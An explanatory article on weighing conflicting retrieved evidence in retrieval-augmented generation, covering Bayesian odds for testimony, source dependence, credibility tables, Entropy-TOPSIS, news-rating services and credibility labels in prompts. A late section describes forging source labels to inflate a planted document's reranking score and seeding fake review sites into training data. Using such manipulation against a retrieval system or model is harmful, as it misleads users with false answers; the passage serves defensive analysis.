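# Resolving conflicts in retrieved evidence by source credibility, model confidence and agreement

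## Conflicting retrieved evidence and what weighing it well requires

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents that look relevant to a question, and a language model composes an answer from the question and the documents. Sometimes the documents contradict each other. Suppose someone asks whether a town had a railway station by 1900, and the search returns three pages. According to the county archive's page, it did. According to a travel blog and a post on a local-history forum, the station came later. The model could follow the archive because archives are usually careful, or the other two pages because there are two of them. It could also ignore all three and answer from its training, or describe the disagreement and let the user judge. Researchers have built methods around all of these options, and the methods differ mainly in what they count as a reason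 to believe one page over another.

### How the conflicts arise

A model's parametric memory is what it learned in training and can recall without any document. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Models that rely on memory alone often make up facts, and developers adopted retrieval largely to reduce such errors. But retrieval introduces errors of its own. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces contradictions among retrieved documents to ambiguous names, outdated pages and false or misleading information. In the station example, two towns may share a name, the blogger may have used an old guidebook, or somebody may have got the year wrong.

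The survey *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) sorts the conflicts into two kinds. In a conflict with memory, a retrieved document contradicts the answer the model would give without it. In a conflict between documents, two or more of them support answers that cannot all be true. The station example is a conflict between documents, and it is also a conflict with memory if the model already favors one answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists a further kind, in which the model's memory is inconsistent and the model gives different answers when the same question is phrased differently. This can happen without any retrieved documents, but it matters for retrieval because an inconsistent memory is less reliable evidence against the documents.

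Pages can also look contradictory when they are not. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides conflicts between documents into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. If the forum post is about a second station on the other side of town, both pages may be right, and the system should clarify which station the question is about. Choosing the more trustworthy page would discard a true statement. The accompanying dataset has 5,781 samples, some with conflicts that a reader can notice only after several steps of reasoning. Before weighing the pages, a system must therefore notice the conflict and establish that the answers cannot both be true.

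### Reliability, credibility, confidence and agreement

Source reliability is how often a source is right on the kind of question at issue. Source credibility is an estimate of that reliability, whether it comes from a person, a rating or a model. Schuster and colleagues, drawing on research in communication and psychology, treat credibility as an attitude towards a message's source. They separate presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions (government offices keep careful records), from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report. Either can be a poor guide to reliability, since even an obscure forum may have a contributor who has read every timetable since 1880.

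Confidence is how sure the model is of an answer, whereas reliability is a property of the source, so a model can be very sure of something it took from a bad page. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured confidence in three ways: they asked the model to state a number, read off the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and sampled repeated answers. Confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, which means that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

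Agreement is the number of documents that support an answer. It is a property of the collection as a whole, and its worth depends on how reliable the agreeing sources are and how they came to agree.

### The rule for weighing testimony

Probability theory gives a standard for combining such reports. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) sets out a form of Bayes' theorem in which the new odds equal the old odds times a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

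If a source is right with probability r whether the claim is true or false, it reports "yes" with probability r when the claim is true and 1 − r when it is false. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r/(1 − r), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. When the sources are independent, their factors multiply.

Now let the archive be source A, with a reliability of 0.9, and let the blog and the forum be B and C, with 0.6 each. Before reading anything, the model has no view either way, so the odds are 1. A's report multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. B and C each divide them by 0.6/0.4, which is 1.5. The result is

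9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4,

or four to one in favour of a station by 1900. That is a probability of 0.8, although most of the pages point the other way.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because factors that multiply become terms that add. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence" in 1878, and *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Alan Turing and I. J. Good, among others, with rediscovering it independently. In natural logarithms, A adds about 2.2, B and C subtract about 0.4 each, and about 1.4 remains. Outweighing A would take six independent sources of B's quality. A source with r = 0.5 adds nothing because it is no more accurate than a coin flip, and a report from a source with r below 0.5 is evidence against what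 it reports.

This does not make majorities suspect in general. If all three sources had a reliability of 0.6, the odds would favour the two that agree by 1.5 to 1. With B and C at 0.6, A prevails only if its own reliability is above about 0.69. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, works through a case with witnesses who are equally likely to lie about the colour of balls from a box. Two report white and a third reports black. The resulting trust is 83 per cent in each of the first two and 76 per cent in the third. A reader with no grounds for rating one witness above another does well to lean towards the larger group, to the degree the formula gives.

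The same scheme handles conflict between the documents and the model's memory, which supplies the prior odds. A model that gave the station a 10 per cent chance before reading starts from odds of 1 to 9. The three reports multiply those odds by 4, so the model should end at 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. Memory should enter the calculation only as the starting point. A model that also marks down the archive's report for contradicting memory counts memory twice. The scheme also requires memory and the documents to be independent, which is doubtful if the training data included the pages that the search returned.

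### What the rule assumes

The factor r/(1 − r) is exact only when there are two possible answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general case, which adds a second term for how surprising the source's particular error would be. If there are k possible answers and a source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones, a report multiplies the odds of its answer against any rival by (k − 1) × r/(1 − r).

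This changes the station example. Suppose the question is which year the station opened, and A gives one year while B and C both give another. With four possible years, the odds favor A's answer by only 1.33 to 1. With five, the two answers are equally likely, and with six, the answer from B and C is more likely, even though they are the weaker sources. Two mediocre sources that err independently will seldom choose the same wrong year, so their agreement is a sign that they are right. The effect disappears if sources are especially likely to give one particular wrong year, for example because a popular guidebook once printed it. The calculation then has to include which mistakes people usually make, and a single reliability score per source does not contain that information.

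Using a single score r, with weight r/(1 − r), also assumes that a source is as likely to affirm a false claim as to deny a true one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, instead describe a source with two numbers, the probability p that it affirms a true claim and the probability q that it affirms a false one. For a source that is always right, p is 1 and q is 0, while for one that answers at random the two are equal. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by p/q. If a gazetteer credits nearly every town with a station, p might be 0.9 and q 0.6. Its "yes" would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, but its rare "no" would divide them by 4.

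The reader may also not know r. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare models for a reader who must judge the claim and the source at the same time. In the simpler model, which also comes from Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, and the reader does not know which. If the reader puts the chance of a reliable source at 0.8 and expects a randomiser to affirm the claim half the time, a claim with even odds gets the same result as with the archive's 0.9. A surprising report, however, changes the reader's view of both the claim and the source. If the reader thought the claim only 10 per cent likely, one affirmative report raises that to 50 per cent and lowers the chance that the source is reliable from 0.8 to about 0.44.

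The second model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for every degree of reliability, down to the systematic liar. A reader who starts out distrustful enough will then take a source's "yes" as evidence for "no". Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that starting assumptions can decide whether a report supports or undermines a claim. After simulating both models, they conclude that neither solves the bootstrapping problem of learning whom to trust from the same reports whose truth is in doubt. In retrieval, a model that rates sources by how well they match its memory will rate sources that share its mistakes highly. Information about reliability has to come from somewhere else, such as past answers that somebody has checked.

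Independence is the assumption that retrieved web pages most often violate. In Bovens and Hartmann's formulation, a source's report does not depend on what the others report once the truth of the matter is fixed. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), imagines one community whose members speak independently and another whose members tend to back each other up only when they are making things up. Two matching statements are better evidence than one in the first community but worse in the second. The value of agreement therefore depends on how the reports came about, and the number of reports alone cannot determine it. For example, if the forum post merely copied the blog, the odds in the station example would be 6 instead of 4.

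### Responding to reasons

Few people would do these sums in their heads, and a language model need not do them explicitly, but they determine which facts should change an answer and by roughly how much. Reason-sensitive updating means changing an answer when, and only when, facts that bear on its truth change, and by about as much as those facts warrant. Heuristic reweighting means giving a cue, such as a source label or a count, a fixed weight whether or not it bears on the claim at hand. Both may yield the same answers for years. A system that gives archives a fixed bonus and one that uses the archive's track record both get the station right. They behave differently when that track record turns out to be poor, or when the archive is reliable on parish registers but not on railways.

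Pollock's work on defeasible reasoning provides terms for such cases. In this kind of reasoning, good premises support a conclusion that further information may still overturn, and Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the usual link between premises and conclusion holds in a particular case. Pollock's example is an object that looks red. Someone who learns that red lamps are shining on it loses the reason to think it is red, but gains no reason to think it is another colour, since red things also look red under red light.

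In the station example, another independent page with a later date would be a rebutting defeater for the archive's claim. The discovery that the archive's page concerns a different town of the same name would be an undercutting defeater. Rebuttal adds a term with the opposite sign to the log-odds and leaves A's 2.2 in place, whereas undercutting shrinks the 2.2 towards zero. A system that attaches a fixed weight to a label can account for the rebuttal but not the undercutting, because undercutting leaves the label, and therefore its weight, unchanged.

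Pollock also describes a special case that applies to reliability scores. An inference from a general rate fails once someone knows a different rate for a narrower class that includes the case at hand. If the archive is right nine times in ten over all subjects but only six times in ten on railway dates, the narrower figure applies. The odds then fall from 4 to 0.67, and the better answer is that the town had no station by 1900.

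His distinction does not depend on the Bayesian rule, and he opposed treating the strength of arguments as probability. He observed that a hundred independent premises, each 99 per cent probable, have a joint probability of only 37 per cent, yet an engineer will calculate the size of a girder from a hundred measurements without hesitation. He also doubted that separate reasons for a belief add up. For testimony, though, he relied on the probability that a claim is true given that both people assert it, and there he agrees with the Bayesians.

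To respond to an undercutter, a system has to recognise that the fact matters and then change its answer because of it, and it may be able to do only one of these. Work on moral responsibility makes a similar distinction. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, tie responsibility to a form of control in which a person's action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain that on this account control involves receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. In their example, Marcia is depressed and leaves a friend stranded at the airport. She knows that her promise was a reason to go, and she would have got up if the flat had been on fire. Her depression has weakened her reactivity but left her receptivity intact.

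The same distinction between recognition and use applies to a model that reads documents. Recognition is the model's ability to identify, when asked directly, which source is better or which reports are independent. Use is how much that information changes its answer when claims conflict.

The standards cannot be applied unchanged to weighing evidence. Fischer and Ravizza require that recognition of reasons follow an understandable pattern. Coates and Swenson illustrate this with Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but does not see a price of $1,001 or $2,000 that way, and so has failed to grasp what makes the price a reason. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza's account requires only one possible situation in which the person would act on a sufficient reason. That may be enough as a minimum for blame, but it is much too weak for weighing evidence,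 since a model that changed sides in one case out of a thousand would pass. A model's use of evidence must also follow an understandable pattern. A model that gives weight to a record of 90 per cent and none to a record of 85 per cent fails in the same way as Eric.

### Four behavioural tests

These ideas lead to four tests in which an experimenter changes one thing in the input and observes the effect on the answer. Kim and colleagues borrow from Bayesian epistemology the view of belief as a quantity that evidence should raise or lower, and they use a model's confidence to measure it. The tests concern behaviour and need only these measurements, so they leave open whether a model that passes them has beliefs or grasps the reasons as reasons.

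**The answer should change when the sources' track records are swapped.** In this test, the three pages stay word for word the same, names included, and only the records of A and B are exchanged. The archive now has a reliability of 0.6 and the blog 0.9. The odds of a station by 1900 become 1.5/(9 × 1.5), or 1 to 9, so the probability should drop from 0.8 to 0.1. A model that relies on the word "archive" will stay near its first answer. One that moves to 0.6 has moved in the right direction but not far enough, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction. A useful control is to swap the two sources' records on football results, which should not change the answer.

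**An independent report adds evidence that a copy does not.** Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who peeks at three neighbours' answers in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. All three are about equally good at logic, so two against one looks decisive until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth. On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. If Chad would copy Beth whether she was right or wrong, his answer, given hers, has probability 1 either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

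The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on others often use some judgement of their own. Chad may have checked Beth's proof, or satisfied himself that she is good at logic before he looked. *When experts disagree* (2006) likewise denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. The objection is right about such cases, and the ratio can account for them. If Chad always copies Beth's correct answers but catches half of her mistakes, he is twice as likely to copy an answer when it is right as when it is wrong, so his copy doubles the odds that it is right. The test should therefore use copies that involve no checking.

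Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut and one person judges by its head movements, and each method is right 90 per cent of the time. If nobody ever misapplies a method, the millions count as one opinion, and an onlooker should be undecided when the two methods disagree. The same applies to web pages that all take a date from one database, because they have a shared origin, meaning that they derive from one observation, study or author. A model passes the second test if its answer stays the same when it is given another page of that sort but changes when it is given a page based on a separate investigation.

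**Order, popularity and repetition do not matter in themselves.** Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the archive's page should count equally whether it comes first or last. Schuster and colleagues control for order by presenting every pair of conflicting statements both ways round. They then measure how far the probability of an answer shifts when they add source names to otherwise identical text. This separates the effect of the names from any bias the model has toward the first item or the letter A.

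The qualifier "in themselves" is needed because such cues are sometimes informative. A newspaper with a large circulation may have more fact-checkers, and a search engine may rank better pages higher. When nothing else is known about a source, it is reasonable to give its popularity a little weight. Once its record on the relevant kind of question is known, its popularity should add almost no information, so a fair test has to supply that record. A page that repeats the same statement three times still counts as one report.

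**What a model should accept depends on the checks it can perform.** Kawada and Kellis consider a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. Checking the last digit would not reveal this error, because both numbers end in 7, but it would reveal the error if the calculator returned 138. A model that can do this check and still accepts 138 makes a worse mistake than one that accepts 137, because it could have caught the error.

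To detect this, Kawada and Kellis measure three things in separate trials on the same problems: how often the model finds the answer unaided, how often it correctly judges a proposed answer, and how often it adopts a proposed answer when it has to give its own. They count adoptions of correct and incorrect proposals separately. The model should almost never adopt a proposal that it correctly rejects when asked to judge it. The equivalent for documents might be a page that gives 1895 as the year the station opened but 1902 as the year its line reached the town. If the model can point out this inconsistency when asked about it, it should not use the 1895 date in its answer without being asked.

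## Where credibility scores come from

The odds calculation for the railway station needs a reliability for each source, which a retrieval system seldom has. The system can instead use a credibility score, worked out before the model writes its answer. The scores that take the least work to produce come from a table that gives each type of source a number. Others combine several features of a page, or use a rating of the publisher from a ratings company or a language model.

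### A fixed number for each type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such a table at the reranking stage, where a system reorders the documents that the search returned and passes the best few to the model. Ordinary systems rank by similarity, a number for how closely a document matches the question in meaning. The modified rule is

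score = similarity × prior,

where the prior depends only on the type of source:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed work | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report by an organisation | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

In the station example, the county archive would count as government, the travel blog as a blog and the forum post as user-generated. If all three pages had a similarity of 0.8, their scores would be 0.72, 0.40 and 0.32. But if the archive's page mentioned the station only in passing and had a similarity of 0.4, its score would drop to 0.36 and the blog would rank first.

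The priors are assumptions about health sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did not learn them from data and do not present them as optimal. The priors are also not reliabilities in the sense of the odds rule. If they were, the blog's 0.50 would give its report no weight, and the forum's 0.40 would turn its denial into evidence that the station existed.

The test collection held 120 health documents. Ten of them were misleading texts, written to resemble the questions and labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among the five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. "Relevant" meant on the right topic, whatever the source, so the gain does not measure whether the documents were true. Multiplying by a source prior can raise this share only if the favoured source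 types happen to be on topic more often in this collection.

The planted texts are a better guide to that, and the new ranking had only a small effect on them. They filled 16 of the 50 places under the ordinary ranking and 14 under the new one. Their share halved on four questions, stayed the same on four and doubled on two. With ten questions, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory.

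They also used four of the questions to test how much the choice of priors matters. Without priors, 50% of the top five documents were relevant. The share rose to 55% with the priors squeezed into a range of 0.25, and to 80% with the original range of 0.65. Widening the range to 0.89 made no further difference. So the priors have to be far enough apart to overcome differences in similarity, but beyond that the exact spread matters little. The experiment did not test what happens when the table ranks the types in the wrong order for the question.

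A table like this gives evidence about a type of source but none about the claim itself. The scores are still useful if peer-reviewed work really is right more often than blogs, but they give a sound trial and a retracted one the same 0.95. Each score is an inference from a general rate, and Pollock pointed out that such an inference fails once someone knows the rate for a narrower group, such as retracted trials.

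### Combining several criteria

A score can also use features of the individual page. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step system that scores pages only after it has found a conflict between them.

1. **Detect.** Five retrieved documents form ten pairs. A small neural network judges whether each pair conflicts, and when its confidence is below 0.7, a language model decides instead. This is 90.8 per cent accurate, against 95.1 per cent when the language model checks every pair, and costs 62 per cent less.
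2. **Classify.** The system labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a difference of opinion. A 2010 guideline that recommends 400 units of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800 are in temporal conflict.
3. **Resolve.** For temporal conflicts the system prefers the latest document, and for differences of opinion it presents every view. Only factual conflicts go to the credibility score.
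4. **Generate.** A language model writes the answer from the most credible source or sources, and notes the conflict and where each statement came from.

The system uses a separate, simpler rule when the documents conflict with the model's memory. It compares the model's answers with and without the documents, and if they differ, it follows the documents, however good the grounds for the answer from memory.

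The credibility score, Entropy-TOPSIS, starts with a language model that rates each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. The next task is to decide how much each criterion should count, and the formula does this by looking at how unevenly the documents score on it. For each criterion, it divides every document's score by the total to get shares p, and calculates the entropy

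E = −(1/ln m) × Σ p ln p,

where m is the number of documents. E is 1 when all documents have the same score and lower when the scores differ. A criterion's weight is its value of 1 − E, divided by the sum of those values over all criteria.

TOPSIS, an established method for ranking options on several criteria, then defines two hypothetical documents, a best one with the highest score on every criterion and a worst one with the lowest. Each real document's closeness is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻), where D⁺ is its distance from the best and D⁻ is its distance from the worst. The document with the highest closeness ranks first.

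Here is a small example with only two criteria and invented scores for the three station pages:

| Page | Authority | Recency | Closeness, equal weights | Closeness, entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County archive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Travel blog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Forum post | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The authority scores give shares of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.97. The recency scores give 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, with an entropy of 0.89. Recency therefore gets a weight of 0.80 and authority 0.20. With each score multiplied by its weight, the archive is 0.24 from the best document and 0.08 from the worst, so its closeness is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.24), or 0.25. The archive would have won with equal weights, but the blog wins easily with entropy weights because the pages' recency scores differ proportionally more than their authority scores.

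But the age of a web page has little to do with whether a town had a station by 1900. Entropy measures how well a criterion separates the documents, and a criterion can separate them well without showing which ones are correct. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. In Wang and colleagues' data, authority had the largest weight (0.312), followed by recency (0.245), and changing all the weights by 10 per cent altered the final ranking in only 4.8 per cent of cases.

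On 200 factual conflicts for which people had judged which source to choose, Entropy-TOPSIS chose correctly 82.7 per cent of the time. Fixed weights set by hand reached 75.6 per cent, so the reported gain is 7.1 percentage points. Equal weights reached 71.2 per cent and random choice 53.4 per cent. Asking the language model which source to prefer reached 78.3 per cent, which achieves more than a third of the gain over hand-set weights without any formula.

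The complete system also gave more correct answers than the strongest competing system, by 5.3 to 6.1 points on three sets of questions. A language model graded the answers, and the system's tidy annotations may have raised its scores. The lead was 3.1 to 3.7 points when the annotations were removed and no similar correction was made for the competing systems. These figures cover the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the credibility score contributed.

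Some of the five criteria bear more directly on the claim than a source label does. A specific page that answers the question may deserve more attention than a vague one. But a page can be specific, recent and wrong, and none of the criteria requires anyone to check the station's date. Consistency depends on the other documents, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can favour a mistaken majority. The authority score is also a language model's impression, even if the calculations that use it are exact.

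### Ratings from organisations

Several organisations already rate the credibility of news sources. NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists who score websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists these criteria, which include not repeatedly publishing false content and regularly correcting errors. Several others require a site to disclose information such as who owns it, who wrote an article and which items are advertising. These criteria are sensible for judging a publisher, but a site can meet the disclosure criteria and still get a fact wrong, such as a date.

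In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) conclude that experts largely agree on which sites are better than others. They compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. After statistically filling in the missing ratings, they found that a single underlying score accounted for 68 per cent of the variation.

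Some of this agreement arises because the Iffy index, one of the six, draws its entries from sites that another, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), rated low in credibility. Scores for the same site can also differ widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-wing site Common Dreams scored 0.75 with MBFC and 0.03 with a panel of professional fact-checkers. The site whatdoesitmean.com scored 0 with the fact-checkers but 1 on the Iffy index, because Iffy lists only unreliable sites and Lin and colleagues gave a 1 to every site it left out.

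Even if raters rank sites in a similar order, their scores don't give a system a safe cut-off. The fact-checkers gave scores below 0.6 to 80 per cent of the sites they rated, while the company Ad Fontes Media did so for 29 per cent, partly because the two groups covered different sites. NewsGuard has used 60 as the line between reliable and unreliable. It gave Fox News 57 in the 2022 data that Lin and colleagues used, and more recently 69.5, according to Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism*. A system that discards everything below 60 would have switched from ignoring the channel to accepting it after a rise of only 12.5 points.

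NewsGuard sells its ratings, and AI companies are among the buyers (WTOP News, *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood*, 2026). The ratings have also become politically contentious. NewsGuard gave the conservative network Newsmax a score of 20, and the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of trying to suppress conservative speech. The commission withdrew its demand for documents in April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute*, 2026), but the litigation continued, with a hearing in October (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026). A developer who buys the ratings is therefore relying on contested judgments, though the dispute doesn't settle whether 20 is the right score.

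### Ratings from language models

Human raters cannot keep up with the web, but language models could rate more sites. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1 for each. The models could also mark a site as unknown. Larger models did this more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

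On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with the combined expert ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, agreement among the nine models is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters would be.

The measure of political bias was the model's rating minus the expert rating, compared between left-leaning and right-leaning sites. By default, seven of the nine models favoured the left to a statistically significant degree. This is bias relative to the experts, so any slant in their ratings would affect the result. When the prompt said that the model identified as a Republican, every model tilted towards right-leaning sites. This second result doesn't depend on the experts being right, because the sites were the same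 and the models had no good reason to change their ratings.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, found a similar asymmetry in six models that read each site's homepage text. Among the outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models more often called right-leaning ones unreliable. Loru and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the training data, where extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, rather than to a partisan preference.

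The models did nearly as well when given only the web address, without the homepage. On the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds, Google's Gemini fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. The models apparently relied mostly on what they had learned about the outlet in training. Such a rating reflects the outlet's reputation and would hardly change if today's homepage were full of errors.

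These audits used models from 2024 and 2025. More recently, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) asked GPT-5.5 to sort 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from what it knew of them. Half of the sites were new, and the rest were familiar ones with recent articles. GPT-5.5 was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

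### Reputation, topic and forged labels

Reputation can be a poor guide to reliability because a newspaper can keep its good name for years after its standards fall, and a careful new site has no reputation at all. Eldifrawi and colleagues instead rated 300 sites on their record, using 25,141 articles. Their system does not use the site's name. A language model checks each article against Google search results and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. It also looks for propaganda, political bias and deceptive headlines. An article published n years before the site's latest one gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so recent articles count for more. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, turns the weighted shares into a rating.

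This score agreed with MBFC's rating for 88 per cent of the sites, or 83 per cent without the weighting by date. On the 60 sites where GPT-5.5 had failed, agreement was 92 per cent. The share of factual articles mattered most, while web design contributed nothing and popularity almost nothing. This is encouraging because it means the score depends on what the site published.

However, the system needs enough articles from each site. One site had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The 2025 article made up 71 per cent of the total weight, so a mistake about it moved the site's rating from medium to high. The system also rated Fox News highly based on one neutral, factual article. Eldifrawi and colleagues count this as an error because MBFC rates the channel low, although NewsGuard's score of 69.5 would put it above the threshold. The target is therefore still a rater's opinion, and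 the checking relies on search results whose own credibility somebody has to assume.

A source's record can also be built from a system's answers. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025), users report whether an answer was correct, and the sources that contributed to it gain or lose points. This measures something closer to reliability, if the users know the right answer. The system also has to work out which sources contributed to an answer, and models sometimes answer without using the documents.

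A source's good record on one subject may be weak evidence of its reliability on another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single rating treats everything on a site as equally good, even though poor sites often reprint sound agency reports. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which covers research on estimating facts and source reliability together, describes treating one website as several sources, each with its own reliability for a topic or type of fact. The archive could then have one score for parish registers and another for railways.

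Scoring a source by topic leaves fewer checked statements behind each score. Suppose somebody has checked 100 of the archive's statements and found 90 correct, but only ten concern railways, and six of those are correct. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its reliability on railways runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. At the upper end, the archive's report multiplies the odds of a station by almost 5, and at the lower end it is evidence against a station. A sensible system would start from the source's overall record and give more weight to its record on the topic as checks on that topic accumulate. None of the type tables or site ratings above does this, because each gives a source the same score whatever the question is about.

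Labels can also be faked. Under the reranking rule, a writer who marks an AI-generated article as peer-reviewed raises its prior from 0.30 to 0.95 and more than triples its score. Deleting the label also raises the prior, to the 0.35 assigned to "unknown" sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that planted texts with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress. They concede that someone who knows the system could bypass the penalty entirely.

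The best defence is to prevent the document from influencing its own score. A system can use the address from which it fetched the page and ignore what the page says about itself. The blockchain project also stores source reliabilities in a shared record that is meant to be hard to alter. This protects the score from tampering but doesn't make it accurate. A site with a high score can still be hacked or publish a false article, and the resulting page would get the same high score.

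When a language model rates sources, there may be no separate record to protect. Yang and Menczer point out that bad actors could set up fake websites that review news sources, hoping the reviews end up in training data. The fake reviews would then be part of what the model learned about the publisher, and checking the page's address would not reveal them.

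## Making a model act on a credibility score

A credibility score used only for ranking has no further effect once the model receives the pages. If the county archive's page and the forum post both reach the top five, the model receives both texts but not their scores. Developers can make the score affect the answer in three ways. They can write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives, as a heading on each page, such as "high credibility" or "low credibility". They can train the model on examples with such headings so that it learns to use them. Or they can leave the text unchanged and alter the model's internal calculations so that a page with a low score contributes less to the answer.

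Developers could also delete every page with a low score. The usual objection is that scores are often wrong and poor sources are sometimes right, so a low-rated page may still contain something useful.

### Labels in the prompt

Work on this problem largely starts with *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which calls its approach Credibility-aware Generation. Pan and colleagues first had six existing models answer questions from retrieved documents, once with the documents alone and once with a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the labels raised ChatGPT's share of correct answers from 0.334 to 0.422, but lowered LLaMA-2-13B's from 0.366 to 0.360 and the larger LLaMA-2-70B's from 0.418 to 0.398. Pan and colleagues concluded that even advanced models had limited sensitivity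 to credibility labels.

That conclusion fits the open models better than it fits ChatGPT. Pan and colleagues also built NewsPollutedQA, a test in which fabricated news articles compete with a true one. Labels raised ChatGPT's score from 0.340 to 0.604 when half the articles were fake, and from 0.231 to 0.408 when three quarters were. LLaMA-2-13B gained about two points when three quarters were fake. Newer models differ even more in how they respond to this kind of information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) swapped the track records of two disagreeing sources. Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not change, while GPT-6 Sol's reversed completely.

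How the label is written also matters. When Pan and colleagues replaced the three levels with scores from 0 to 9, performance fell in 12 of 16 cases, which covered four models on four sets of questions. Numerical scores are still popular. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a trust score to choose documents, then prints each document's score beside it in the prompt.

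### Training on labelled documents

Since labels alone did little for the open models, Pan and colleagues trained three of them to use labels. They also needed a definition of credibility for their test questions, and settled on

Cred = min(max(R − floor(T/threshold), 1), S).

R is the document's relevance to the question and S is the reliability of its source, both scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the time between the document's publication and the question. The threshold is how long news on the subject stays current. A language model picks it from five options between one week and six months. "Floor" means rounding down.

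Suppose a traveller asks whether the town's station is open now, and the threshold is 30 days. A good local newspaper answered this question 70 days ago, so R and S are both 3. Dividing 70 by 30 and rounding down gives 2, so relevance (R) drops from 3 to 1 and the article's credibility is low. If the article were 40 days old, its relevance would drop by only one level and its credibility would be medium. An anonymous post from this morning, with R at 3 and S at 1, also has low credibility.

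The label therefore depends only on a document's worst feature, and it does not show which feature that was. The newspaper article, the anonymous post and a page about a different town would all get the same "low", but a careful reader would treat them differently. The newspaper article was probably right 70 days ago, so it is good evidence about the past. The anonymous post may never have been right, and the page about the other town is irrelevant, so it is no evidence either way.

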